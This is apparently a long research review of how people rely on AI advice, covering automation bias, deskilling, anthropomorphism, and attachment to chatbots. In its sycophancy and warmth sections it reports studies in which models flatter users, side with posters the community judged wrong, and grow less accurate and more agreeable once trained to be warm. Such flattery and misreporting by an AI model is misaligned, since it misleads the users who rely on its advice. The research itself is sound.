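*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were unaided. The review also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The figures for very experienced radiologists were 82% and 46%. Expertise helped, but even the experts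 were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions were only categories on a rating scale, so people evidently defer to a machine even when it produces no fluent text.

Evidence from ordinary medical practice is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing the clinical notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. The two groups' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly either. The doctors do not seem to have copied the model's assessments wholesale. But the researchers did not plant errors, as the Pakistani team had, so the trial does not show whether the doctors would have noticed one.

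### Advice that agrees with the user

A chatbot can also mislead people by confirming what they already think. The two measures of reliance don't capture this, because they exclude every case where the person and the system agree at the start. Agreement may also make people less careful. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which people examined an AI system's reasoning less closely when they agreed with its conclusion.

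Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models responding to requests for personal advice endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model over eight rounds of chat. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. In the other two experiments, neither a warmer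 style nor labelling the reply as written by a human or an AI system made a significant difference to people's judgements.

Cheng and colleagues measured what participants intended to do, not whether they actually apologized. Every participant received either flattering or frank advice, so the experiments show that flattering advice is worse than frank advice, but not that it is worse than no advice.

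Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include people who received no advice. Each of the 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first stated which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot. The standard chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a user's leaning than against it. Yet it reduced the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, and it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer. A version that the experimenters made more sycophantic reduced the gap less, but still did not push people further apart than no chat did. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82% expected the chatbot to polarise people's choices.

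The two sets of results are compatible. Someone deciding how to invest may learn something new even from a flattering adviser. In a quarrel, a person often most needs to hear about the other side, and Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) noted in a preprint of the same title that the sycophantic model mentioned the other person's perspective less often. Sycophancy seems to reduce the value of advice everywhere, and to do net harm mainly where the advice contains little information apart from approval.

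*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains how even a careful reasoner can be misled. Suppose a man guesses the rule behind a series of numbers and asks a chatbot for more examples. If the chatbot picks examples to fit his guess instead of drawing them from the true rule, he will count each one as new support, even though it is no evidence that he is right. In an experiment with this setup, using an ordinary GPT model had a small effect, raising people's confidence in their own hypothesis by 5.4 points on average.

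Users do not seem to want unlimited flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one. But in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people gave a deliberately objective assistant an average of 3.66 out of 5 for respect, and the most sycophantic version 4.47. If both results hold more widely, developers have a commercial reason to keep a moderate amount of sycophancy, but not to add more.

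### When people rely too little

People become less willing to use an algorithm after they see it make mistakes, as Dietvorst and colleagues found with statistical forecasts. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites evidence that people are less willing to rely on algorithms for subjective tasks, and that they may accept advice despite reservations about the system that gave it. Overestimating one's own ability, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls an "illusion of human competence," can also hinder appropriate reliance. For example, an experienced manager may reject a sound AI-generated draft because he overrates his own writing, even if he has no objection to using AI.

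In other situations people prefer the machine's output. Zhang and Gosline's evaluators preferred its advertisements, and Steyvers and colleagues' participants chose the model's answer in 82% of multiple-choice responses. Those participants faced hard questions outside their own fields, where they had few ideas of their own to defend. Aversion to AI is therefore unlikely to be a fixed trait. A woman might reject a chatbot's advice on her father's funeral speech but accept its answer about inheritance tax, even though its advice on the speech could be more reliable.

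A 2024 trial with 50 American doctors suggests that people can perform worse when they rely on AI too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors who could use a language model as well as their usual resources had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, while those with only the usual resources scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so doctors with access to it could apparently have improved much more than they did.

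This fits NIST's claim that experts may deprive themselves and others of the benefits of generative AI, but the reason is not clear from the scores. Some doctors may have distrusted the model, and others may have asked it narrow questions that left out half the case. Skill at using the model would help only the second group. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that a later trial of GPT-4 found a modest improvement, and that benefits may be stronger when doctors receive AI training or when the model is part of a collaborative workflow. If so, part of the shortfall may have come from inexperience. The written cases may also have made the model look better than it is, since someone had already collected and selected the relevant facts for it.

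### When is deferring the right choice?

If a model is better than its user at a task, much of what looks like over-reliance may be good sense. Schemmer and colleagues accept this for errors with no detectable pattern, where a person who wants the most correct answers should always follow whichever is right more often, the model or their own judgment. If a user is right 50% of the time on a subject and follows a model that is right 99% of the time, they will accept some false answers, but far fewer than if they relied on themselves.

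When a person replaces some of a model's answers with their own, overall accuracy changes by s × (h − m), where s is the share of answers replaced, h is the person's accuracy on those questions, and m is the model's accuracy on the same questions. Overruling the model therefore raises accuracy only if the person is more accurate than the model on those particular questions, and comparing the overall accuracy of the person and the model can be a poor guide to that.

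In multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants replaced the model's answer about 18% of the time. Their replacements were right in 33% of cases, while the answers they rejected would have been right in 39%, so the changes lowered overall accuracy by about one percentage point (0.18 × 6). The models were right about half of the time overall, so participants had some sense of which answers were weak, but they didn't have better ones. In that situation, it makes more sense to look up a source or ask a specialist than to guess.

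Research on human-AI teams suggests that people often rely on AI too much or too little. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis in 2024 of 106 experiments, mostly with older types of AI. People did better with AI than alone, but on average the team did worse than the better of its two members. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which summarises the results, reports that teaming up reduced performance in making decisions but improved it in creating content. When the AI was better than the human, the team usually did worse than the AI alone, but when the human was better, the team beat both. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which people were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the team 69%.

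The pattern has persisted with generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse new experiments, and pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with generative AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, and results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace.

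Where the AI was the stronger partner, these losses mean that people's changes to its answers did more harm than good. People must have rejected too much good advice or corrected the wrong cases, so the losses should not be blamed on automation bias. Over-reliance is a better explanation where the human is stronger and the team still does worse than the human alone.

The argument for deferring has limits. In the comparisons, speed, accuracy and creative quality are treated as interchangeable, and an average can hide a few very harmful errors. A model may also do well on a tidy written case and badly on a patient who has forgotten to mention a medicine. Deference is excessive when the person has evidence that the model lacks, or could get it with little effort compared with the possible harm. Skitka and colleagues' students could have found the answer by glancing at the gauges. A layperson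 who asks a chatbot about a rare disease usually can't get such evidence from intuition, but might by calling a doctor.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This could be because people then don't have to supervise an AI that does the job better than they do. But the analysis was exploratory, and tasks that are easy to divide may differ from other tasks in several ways.

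### Does relying on AI weaken people's skills?

Deferring to AI can be right in each individual case and still leave a person less able to judge later ones. Bainbridge worried that operators of newly automated plants were relying on skills they had learned in years of manual work, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills.

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI, before and after their clinics introduced it. The share in which doctors found such growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). But the study covered only 19 doctors, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. The number of growths found per procedure and the detection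 of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill.

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines deskilling more strictly, as the difference between how well people decide without help after a period of assistance and how well they would have decided if they had never been assisted. A before-and-after study cannot show how well they would have decided without that period of assistance. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes introducing a system to randomly chosen teams first and planting errors with known answers, so researchers can distinguish lost skill from changes in patients or effort.

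Experiments with beginners are consistent with the colonoscopy study. Shen and Tamkin studied 52 novice software engineers and found that those with AI help were worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding bugs, especially if they used the help passively. *Brainrot* (2026) reports that they were also not significantly faster. These engineers may have missed a chance to learn a skill, which is different from losing one they already had.

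In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles with a simulated assistant and later without it. When the experimenters made help easier to get, people asked for it more often, and those who asked did worse once the assistant was gone. This does not prove that the help caused their worse performance, because people who find puzzles difficult would probably ask for more help and also do worse later. The evidence that AI can hinder learning is currently stronger than the evidence that it weakens established expertise, though neither body of research is large.

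### Which remedies have researchers tested?

**Stated uncertainty** looks promising but has had only a limited test. Steyvers and colleagues varied whether an explanation began with words such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", and people adjusted their confidence accordingly. The researchers then selected the responses in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these, people judged the model's accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This simulation used existing responses and did not test whether people would make better decisions. The method also depends on the model's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy, which is least likely on hard questions.

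**Explanations** mainly seem to make people follow advice more often. In the hotel experiment, highlighting the words behind each recommendation reduced under-reliance, raising relative AI reliance from 0.30 to 0.39. Relative self-reliance stayed about the same, so the highlighting did not help people reject bad advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a clearer trade-off. Explanations that included examples made people more likely to accept correct advice than feature-based explanations did, but less likely to reject wrong advice than when they had no explanation.

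*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested explanations in ordinary language and found that they raised appropriate reliance by only two to four percentage points. People overruled wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and in 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An earlier meta-analysis, cited in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), found no significant difference in performance between AI advice with and without explanations, but Vaccaro and colleagues' newer analysis associates explanations with larger gains over people working alone. Both findings could be true, since an explanation that makes people follow a good model more often will raise their scores even if it doesn't help them recognize when the model is wrong.

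**Forced reflection** means making people think before they can accept advice, for instance by asking for their own answer first. *Does More Advice Help?* reports that it reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance. Whether this helps overall depends on how good the model is. A bank might want this step before a large transfer, where a wrong approval is expensive, but not before every routine payment.

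**Training** has produced mixed results. The Pakistani doctors were still misled by planted errors after a 20-hour course, but the study had no untrained group, so they might have done even worse without it. According to *Does More Advice Help?*, AI literacy lessons have worked only for people with certain characteristics.

Skitka tested several remedies in a second flight experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" beside each of the aid's instructions made a significant difference to errors of omission or commission. Students with ordinary training followed an average of 3.84 out of six wrong instructions. Those told to check every instruction followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. Only training specifically about the two kinds of error had a clear effect, reducing the average to 2.59.

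Even that training did not reduce errors of omission. A trained person can check a wrong instruction, but has no sign that anything is wrong when an instruction is missing. A lawyer who has learned to look up every case in a chatbot's memo may catch the invented ones, but she will find an important case that the chatbot left out only if she also does her own research.

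## Why do people treat chatbots as persons, and what does that change?

Weidinger and colleagues argue that people rely too much on chatbots partly because chatbots seem human. Knowing why people see something human in a program would help test that claim. The question came up with one of the first chatbots.

### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* (1966) describes a program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that held typed conversations in ordinary English. The program looked for a keyword in the user's sentence, split the sentence around it and put some of the pieces into a ready-made reply. It could turn "It seems that you hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you" without any information about what hating is. If it found no keyword, it printed a remark such as "Please go on".

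The best-known script for Weizenbaum's ELIZA program imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing without surprising the patient. If a patient mentions a boat trip and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose. ELIZA's users made the same assumption about the program, so they supplied most of the understanding in the conversation. Weizenbaum reported that some users were very hard to convince that the program was not human.

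In *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), Weizenbaum described how his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for a long time and knew it was a machine, typed a few sentences to it and then asked him to leave the room. By 1976 he believed that even very short exposure to such a program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, 2026).

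"Delusional" is a strong word for this evidence, which shows that people will confide in a very simple program but not what they believed about it. Weizenbaum told new users to pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist and to stay in that role, and the conversations deteriorated quickly when they dropped it, so some of what looked like belief may have been cooperation. The secretary may simply not have wanted her boss to read what she was typing, as she might not have wanted him to read her diary.

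### Social rules without belief

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University tested whether people respond to computers as they do to other people. They repeated social psychology experiments with a computer in place of one of the people, and often found the same effect. For example, people evaluated a computer more kindly when it asked for the evaluation itself than when a different computer asked. If they had been sparing the programmer's feelings, it should have made little difference which computer asked.

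*Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) reports the experiment that bears most directly on reliance. Fifty-six students ranked 12 items by their usefulness for surviving in a desert, exchanged information about each item with a computer, and then ranked them again. The program calculated its ranking from the student's, so it disagreed with everyone to the same extent, and it gave everyone the same comments. The experimenters told half of the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the other half that only their own work would count.

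Students who expected a shared evaluation felt more like part of a team. They rated the computer's information as better and friendlier, although it was identical, and they moved their final rankings significantly closer to the computer's. Calling the student and the machine the "blue team" did not affect any of the measures.

This suggests that people can follow a machine's advice more closely when they have a relationship with it, even one that exists only in the instructions. But a shared evaluation also gives students a practical reason to cooperate, so their greater conformity need not mean they were treating the computer as a person. The higher friendliness ratings are harder to explain by this practical reason.

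Nass and colleagues stressed that users know computers do not warrant human treatment. *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) reviews a series of studies and concludes that people apply social rules to computers "mindlessly", out of overlearned habits that the situation triggers before they think about it. It rejects anthropomorphism as the explanation. In one of the studies, people thought a television set presented as a specialist provided better content than a generalist set, though presumably none of them believed the set itself had any expertise.

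However, people do change some of their behaviour when they know the other party is a machine. In a later laboratory experiment, people exchanged messages with a program that gave scripted replies. Those who believed a person in the next room was typing did much more to establish a relationship than those who knew it was a program. Social habits therefore carry over only partly to machines, at least with programs this limited.

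### Why people see a mind

Nass's account explains politeness towards a computer better than it explains a user's sincere belief that a chatbot is fond of him. To explain such beliefs, the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed in *On Seeing Human* (2007) that how strongly people anthropomorphise depends on three factors.

People treat chatbots as persons partly because they know much more about being human than about being a dog, a storm or a language model. They start from the human case and correct it if they know better. An engineer can draw on knowledge of how a model chooses its next word, but a new user may have no other explanation for what it does. People also want to understand and predict a chatbot's behavior. If its answers get worse as a conversation goes on, a user who thinks it is "getting confused" can try something in response, such as starting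 again with a shorter question. A third reason is the wish for company, which should make lonely people more inclined to see a mind in whatever responds to them.

A chatbot is likely to engage all three because it writes like a person, its behaviour is hard to predict, and it replies at any hour. The theory also implies that the same product will affect users differently, so an average over all users could hide a strong effect on a few.

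Expertise protects people less than the theory might suggest. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) note that even experts use the language of intentions when they talk about AI systems. They compare reading fluent text to seeing faces in clouds, because coherent, responsive writing gives the impression of a mind, and knowing that a machine wrote it may not dispel that impression. What people attribute to machines also differed by culture in research on robots that the paper describes. The belief that objects can have spirits was associated with attributing thought to a robot among East Asian participants and emotion among Western participants.

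ELIZA's illusion tended to collapse when a user moved the conversation away from therapy. A language model can keep a conversation going on almost any subject, so users see far fewer failures that would correct their first impression.

### Behaviour, belief and response

When a companion app sends a user the message "I missed you today", the system is behaving in a human-like way. The user may conclude that the system did miss him, which is a belief about its mind. Or he may not believe this and still feel rude about closing the app, which is a social response. People often call all three "anthropomorphism", though any one of them can occur alone.

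*How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (Díaz, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a system's design from the user's perception of it. A designer can give a system human features without any user taking it for a person, and people see happy or sad faces in car headlights that no designer intended. Users may also attribute only some human qualities to a system. Psychologists distinguish agency, such as planning and self-control, from experience, such as pain and pleasure. A user may believe that a chatbot is good at planning holidays without believing that it can feel pleasure.

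These distinctions affect the choice of remedy. A developer can remove the message. A notice that the user is talking to a machine, which some laws now require, can correct a false belief, but it does little for a user who already knows, as Weizenbaum's secretary did, and feels rude anyway.

### What makes a system seem human, and how researchers measure it

Human-like features range from a full persona to details such as a short pause before a reply. Those that matter most for chatbots include:

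- statements of feeling in the first person, such as "I'm so happy for you";
- a spoken voice, particularly one with natural timing and emotional tone;
- memory, or the appearance of it, as when a chatbot asks about last week's job interview;
- a persona with a name, a face and a consistent character;
- claims to a life history, such as a childhood or a weekend by the sea.

Claims to a life history are the easiest to judge, because a language model certainly had no childhood. Whether it could have anything like a feeling is disputed. The other features are harder to rank. Díaz and colleagues report that some features prompt anthropomorphism more than others, and that there is no standard way to evaluate them.

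Researchers can look for such features with a multi-turn test. A person, or a second language model playing a user, holds a whole conversation with the chatbot about, for example, a lonely month in a new city. Human or automated raters then mark each reply for features on a fixed list, and the researchers compare how often and how early each one appears. Single-question tests would miss a good deal, because a chatbot cannot bring up last week's interview in its first reply and may express affection only after the user has done so. A simulated user, however, may confide less or more than a real one.

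Other methods score the text itself. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, used a score that compares how likely a passage is to follow words such as "The friend said" and "The stranger said", according to the small language model GPT-2. In simplified form:

warmth = log [ P(text after "The friend said") / P(text after "The stranger said") ]

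If a reply is four times as likely to come after "friend" as after "stranger", it scores log 4, or about 1.4 with natural logarithms. If it is equally likely after both, it scores 0, and a negative score means it reads more like a stranger's words. The score is easy to calculate for thousands of replies, but it measures the system's behaviour, not the user's belief, so researchers still have to ask people how the replies come across.

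### Does training for warmth make a model less accurate?

The final version of that study is the most substantial evidence so far that a friendlier manner can make a chatbot less reliable. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing their meaning or factual accuracy. They then trained GPT-4o and four open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on the rewritten replies. Each original model and its warm version answered the same questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

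The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. The versions trained to be warm did worse on every task, by 4.9 percentage points in general knowledge and 8.6 points in medicine. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's page about the study, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), most models will call the idea that coughing can prevent a heart attack a hoax, while a warmer one may take it seriously.

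The gap also depended on what else the user wrote. The researchers expanded the questions with sentences in which the user expressed an emotion, deferred to the model or stated a wrong answer as their own belief.

| The user's message | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 |
| Question with admiration or deference | 5.2 |
| Question with sadness | 11.9 |
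| Question with a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| Question with a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These estimates come from separate statistical models, so small differences between the rows mean little. The abstract mentions increases of 10 to 30 points, which makes the typical effect seem larger than it is, since the average for plain questions is 7.4. Still, 7.4 points is a lot. If the error rate rose from 10% to 17.4%, Ana, the imaginary user who checks every answer and spots 70% of the errors, would act on about 52 wrong answers in 1,000 instead of 30.

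Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on one test, and they refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the gap only to 7.0 points. The researchers also trained three models on "cold" rewrites of the same conversations, and these did about as well as their originals or better, so training itself did not cause the gap.

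The researchers compared only 50 of the rewritten messages with the originals, which leaves a gap in the argument. If GPT-4o tended to drop corrections and caveats when it made a reply warmer, the models could have learned inaccuracy from the examples rather than from the tone. The cold rewrites don't rule this out, because a blunt style gives a writer no reason to drop a correction. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets of examples may differ in more than warmth.

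The distinction may not matter much to a developer if the usual ways of making a model warmer also make it more agreeable. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had smaller and less consistent effects. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that developers could reward warmth and accuracy together, or train on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies. It is not yet clear whether that would preserve both qualities. The models in the study date from 2024, and companies with more elaborate training may already avoid some of the loss of accuracy.

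### Does a human-like style raise trust, disclosure or reliance?

The warmth experiments tested models, not users, so they show that a warm model may deserve less trust, but not whether users trust it more. Weidinger and colleagues' claim depends on how people respond, and the evidence on that is mixed.

Several studies found no clear effect of humanlike style or description on people's judgements. In experiments on sycophancy by Cheng and colleagues, flattering content affected people's judgements, but a warmer style made no significant difference. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reviews two other studies, which found that describing AI products in anthropomorphic terms or labelling them as trustworthy or reliable had no overall effect on how people judged them. The effects may have varied with the technology, the wording and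 the outcome.

Other results support the claim. Nass's students followed a computer more closely when they thought their fortunes depended on it. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues in which people who were given certain beliefs about an AI system beforehand found it more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. Díaz and colleagues cite research in which human-like language made a chatbot's users feel more connected to it and more willing to buy. They also cite evidence that too many human features can distract users, strike them as eerie or leave them feeling less in control, so adding such features does not guarantee even a commercial benefit.

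These results may differ because people respond more to what a human-like system seems to offer, such as a shared interest or good intentions, than to a friendly tone alone. This is a guess, since the studies differ in almost every other respect, but it would fit Cheng and colleagues' finding. If it is right, chatbot statements that claim good intentions, such as "I only want what's best for you", deserve more attention than signs of a friendly tone, such as exclamation marks.

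NIST notes in its discussion of dangerous content that people may tell chatbots about mental health problems, and that they react badly to unhelpful responses when they are in distress. This doesn't show that human-like design causes people to confide in chatbots. Some might confide in a chatbot because it is not a person and won't gossip or look shocked, and a more human manner could make them confide less.

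A good experiment would randomly assign people to get the same information from either a plain chatbot or one with a name, a memory and expressed feelings. It would measure how often people dropped their own correct answers for the chatbot's wrong ones, and how much private information they typed. It would have to last for weeks, because memory and familiarity hardly develop in a single session.

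### Does anthropomorphic wording change public opinion?

Many critics worry that journalists and companies writing about AI, and chatbots writing about themselves, use phrases such as "the model thinks" that mislead the public about what these systems can do and who is responsible for them. Hou and colleagues tested this on US residents between January and May 2026. They took published articles about language models or recommendation systems, which suggest films or products, and edited each set into two versions. One stated that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

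Each participant read seven or eight pages in one version and answered questions before and after. The questions covered who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, whether safety testing works and whether AI is good for society. The researchers excluded people who failed a reading test, which left 815 responses, including 97 from people who had read a separate set of articles about the dangers of AI.

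The wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit with an effect and with none, so they can provide evidence that an effect is absent. When they combined the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect for 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive for the other. For language models alone, the evidence favoured no effect for seven outcomes, was inconclusive for five, and weakly supported an effect for one, on whether AI will match human teachers. With 13 outcomes, one weak result could easily be chance.

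The articles about danger did make readers less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. The data on safety testing were about 37 times as likely if confidence had changed as if it had not. The method could therefore detect a shift in opinion, although some of these readers may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

The result weakens the case against anthropomorphic wording, at least for a single reading. It leaves open whether years of headlines have an effect, and a small shift could matter across a whole population. It also concerns opinions about AI in general, and reading that a model "thinks" is very different from talking for months with a chatbot that writes "I think of you".

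### When is anthropomorphism inappropriate?

NIST used the word "inappropriately" in its definition, which implies that some anthropomorphism is acceptable. It would be awkward to read "inappropriately" as simply "mistakenly". Someone would have to settle which mental capacities AI systems have, and Freire and colleagues argue that this question must be asked separately for each capacity. The definition would also cover harmless shorthand, as when a driver says her satnav "wants" her to turn left. And it would exclude people who respond socially to a machine without any mistaken belief, even if that response harms them.

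Díaz and colleagues, who work at Google, treat anthropomorphism as a hazard, meaning a condition that creates the potential for harm. The risk depends on where the system is used. A chatty persona may be useful in an app for practising Spanish and dangerous in one that advises on medicines. Human-like features can also make a system easier to use, since people who struggle with menus and settings can simply ask for what they want. They can help people interact with the system in socially appropriate ways and even judge how far to trust it.

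Freire and colleagues are more wary. They list 21 concerns in five groups, from misplaced trust to effects on institutions, and call it deeply problematic to treat AI systems as friends or trusted experts while it is unclear whether these systems have the capacities people attribute to them. But they too want descriptions that match what a system can do, and they don't claim that all psychological descriptions of AI systems are wrong.

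The hazard view fits the evidence better, since human-like wording and a warm tone often had no measurable effect by themselves. But this view gives developers no threshold. Díaz and colleagues found this problem in focus groups with 30 American technology workers in late 2023. Participants could name many possible harms, but they had competing ideas of what "humanlike" meant and little guidance on what to do about it.

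A more practical test would be whether a user's decision depends on a human trait that the system lacks. Suppose a woman describes a lump in her breast to a chatbot, gets a kind reply and decides not to see a doctor, because "it would have told me if it was worried". A worried friend would ring her the next day. If the chatbot can't follow up, she is relying on an ability it doesn't have, whether or not machines have feelings. Somebody who thanks a chatbot for a recipe isn't relying on any such trait. The woman may take sympathy as a sign that someone is looking after her, which is a more serious mistake because the sympathetic models in the warmth study lost the most accuracy when users were sad.

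This test does not cover the user who knows exactly what the system is and stays up late talking to it because leaving feels unkind. Assessing his case means looking at his attachment and the harm the habit does him, rather than at whether he is mistaken about the system.

By this standard, the objection that the word "hallucination" anthropomorphises AI is minor. NIST prefers "confabulation", but that word also describes something people do. Doctors use it when patients fill gaps in their memory with false recollections, without meaning to deceive. It may be more accurate, because it does not suggest that the model perceives anything. Hou and colleagues did not test single words, but their results give little reason to expect that replacing one will change what the public thinks. NIST's suggested action MS-2.5-004 is to track anthropomorphic features in a system's interface. Users see those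 features every day, so they seem more likely to have an effect.

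## Do people become attached to chatbots, and does it harm them?

In its one sentence on emotional entanglement, NIST claims that users may form emotional bonds with generative AI systems and that these bonds could harm them. Randomised trials have since confirmed that users form such bonds, but the evidence that the bonds harm them is weaker. In studies lasting a few days to a few weeks, researchers have found small effects on loneliness and social life, and usually none on general well-being. They know much less about the small number of people who use chatbots most.

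### Attachment, dependence and harm

A companion app harms a user only if she is worse off, for instance lonelier or more depressed, than she would have been without it. Being attached to the app, or even so dependent on it that she stops seeing her sister, does not by itself show that it has harmed her.

If a woman depends on a chatbot so much that she loses her relationship with her sister, that dependence is very likely harmful. Attachment is not always harmful, since people grow attached to pets and radio presenters without being harmed. Harm can also occur without attachment. For example, a man who asks ChatGPT everything he used to ask his colleagues may end up lonelier.

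### How attachment forms

Attachment can begin with a practical request. Suppose a man asks a chatbot at midnight to help him word a letter to his landlord. It is available when his friends are asleep, so he uses it again. One night he mentions that the dispute is making him ill. Telling a chatbot is easy, because it will not gossip or expect him to listen to its troubles. It replies at once with sympathy and a question, so he tells it more. It also agrees that the landlord is being unreasonable, which a friend might not. If it has a memory, it asks the next evening how he slept. He feels better after these talks and starts to open the app whenever he is low, before thinking of ringing anyone.

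Much of this fits social penetration theory, which explains human friendship as growing closer by sharing more, and more private, things. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Participants felt steadily closer to it, by about 0.19 standard deviations per session, and described their conversations as increasingly intimate.

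People seem to become attached faster to chatbots that validate them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. People rated the sycophantic one 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support and 0.73 higher for making them feel valued, but no better for information. When 500 people tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions without labels, 55% most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best rather than that its advice was more useful.

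Memory seems to affect attachment less than one might expect. Akbulut and colleagues gave some participants a chatbot with summaries of their earlier sessions, some a chatbot with a profile drawn from a questionnaire, and the rest a chatbot that started afresh each day. Closeness grew at about the same rate in every group. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), which reports a four-week trial with 2,028 British adults, found that giving the AI access to earlier chats made people see it as slightly more of a friend, by 3 points on a 100-point scale, but did not make it more likeable. A friendly manner can make a chatbot seem personalised even without memory. Among participants whose chatbot remembered nothing, those with a friendlier version found it 13 points more personalised.

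A few weeks may be too short a test, however. A trial of that length could not produce the kind of shared history a user has with a chatbot that mentions a bereavement on its anniversary.

### How many users are attached?

In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of ChatGPT. The first, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for signs such as affection, pet names or requests for emotional support. No person read the conversations. The study focused on people who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of advanced voice mode on at least one day.

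Even among roughly 6,000 of these heavy users, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. In the top tenth, the signs appeared regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Of the 4,076 users who answered a survey, a minority considered ChatGPT a friend. Emotional conversations are probably even rarer among ordinary users, because most of the signs were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. But ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users at the time, and 1% of them would be more than 4 million people.

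The figures are much higher in surveys that cover any emotional use. A third of Kirk and colleagues' participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, 8% weekly and 4% daily. Far more of these users had turned to general-purpose assistants than to companion apps. NIST was therefore right not to limit its sentence to companion chatbots, although its only source was a study of a single companion chatbot.

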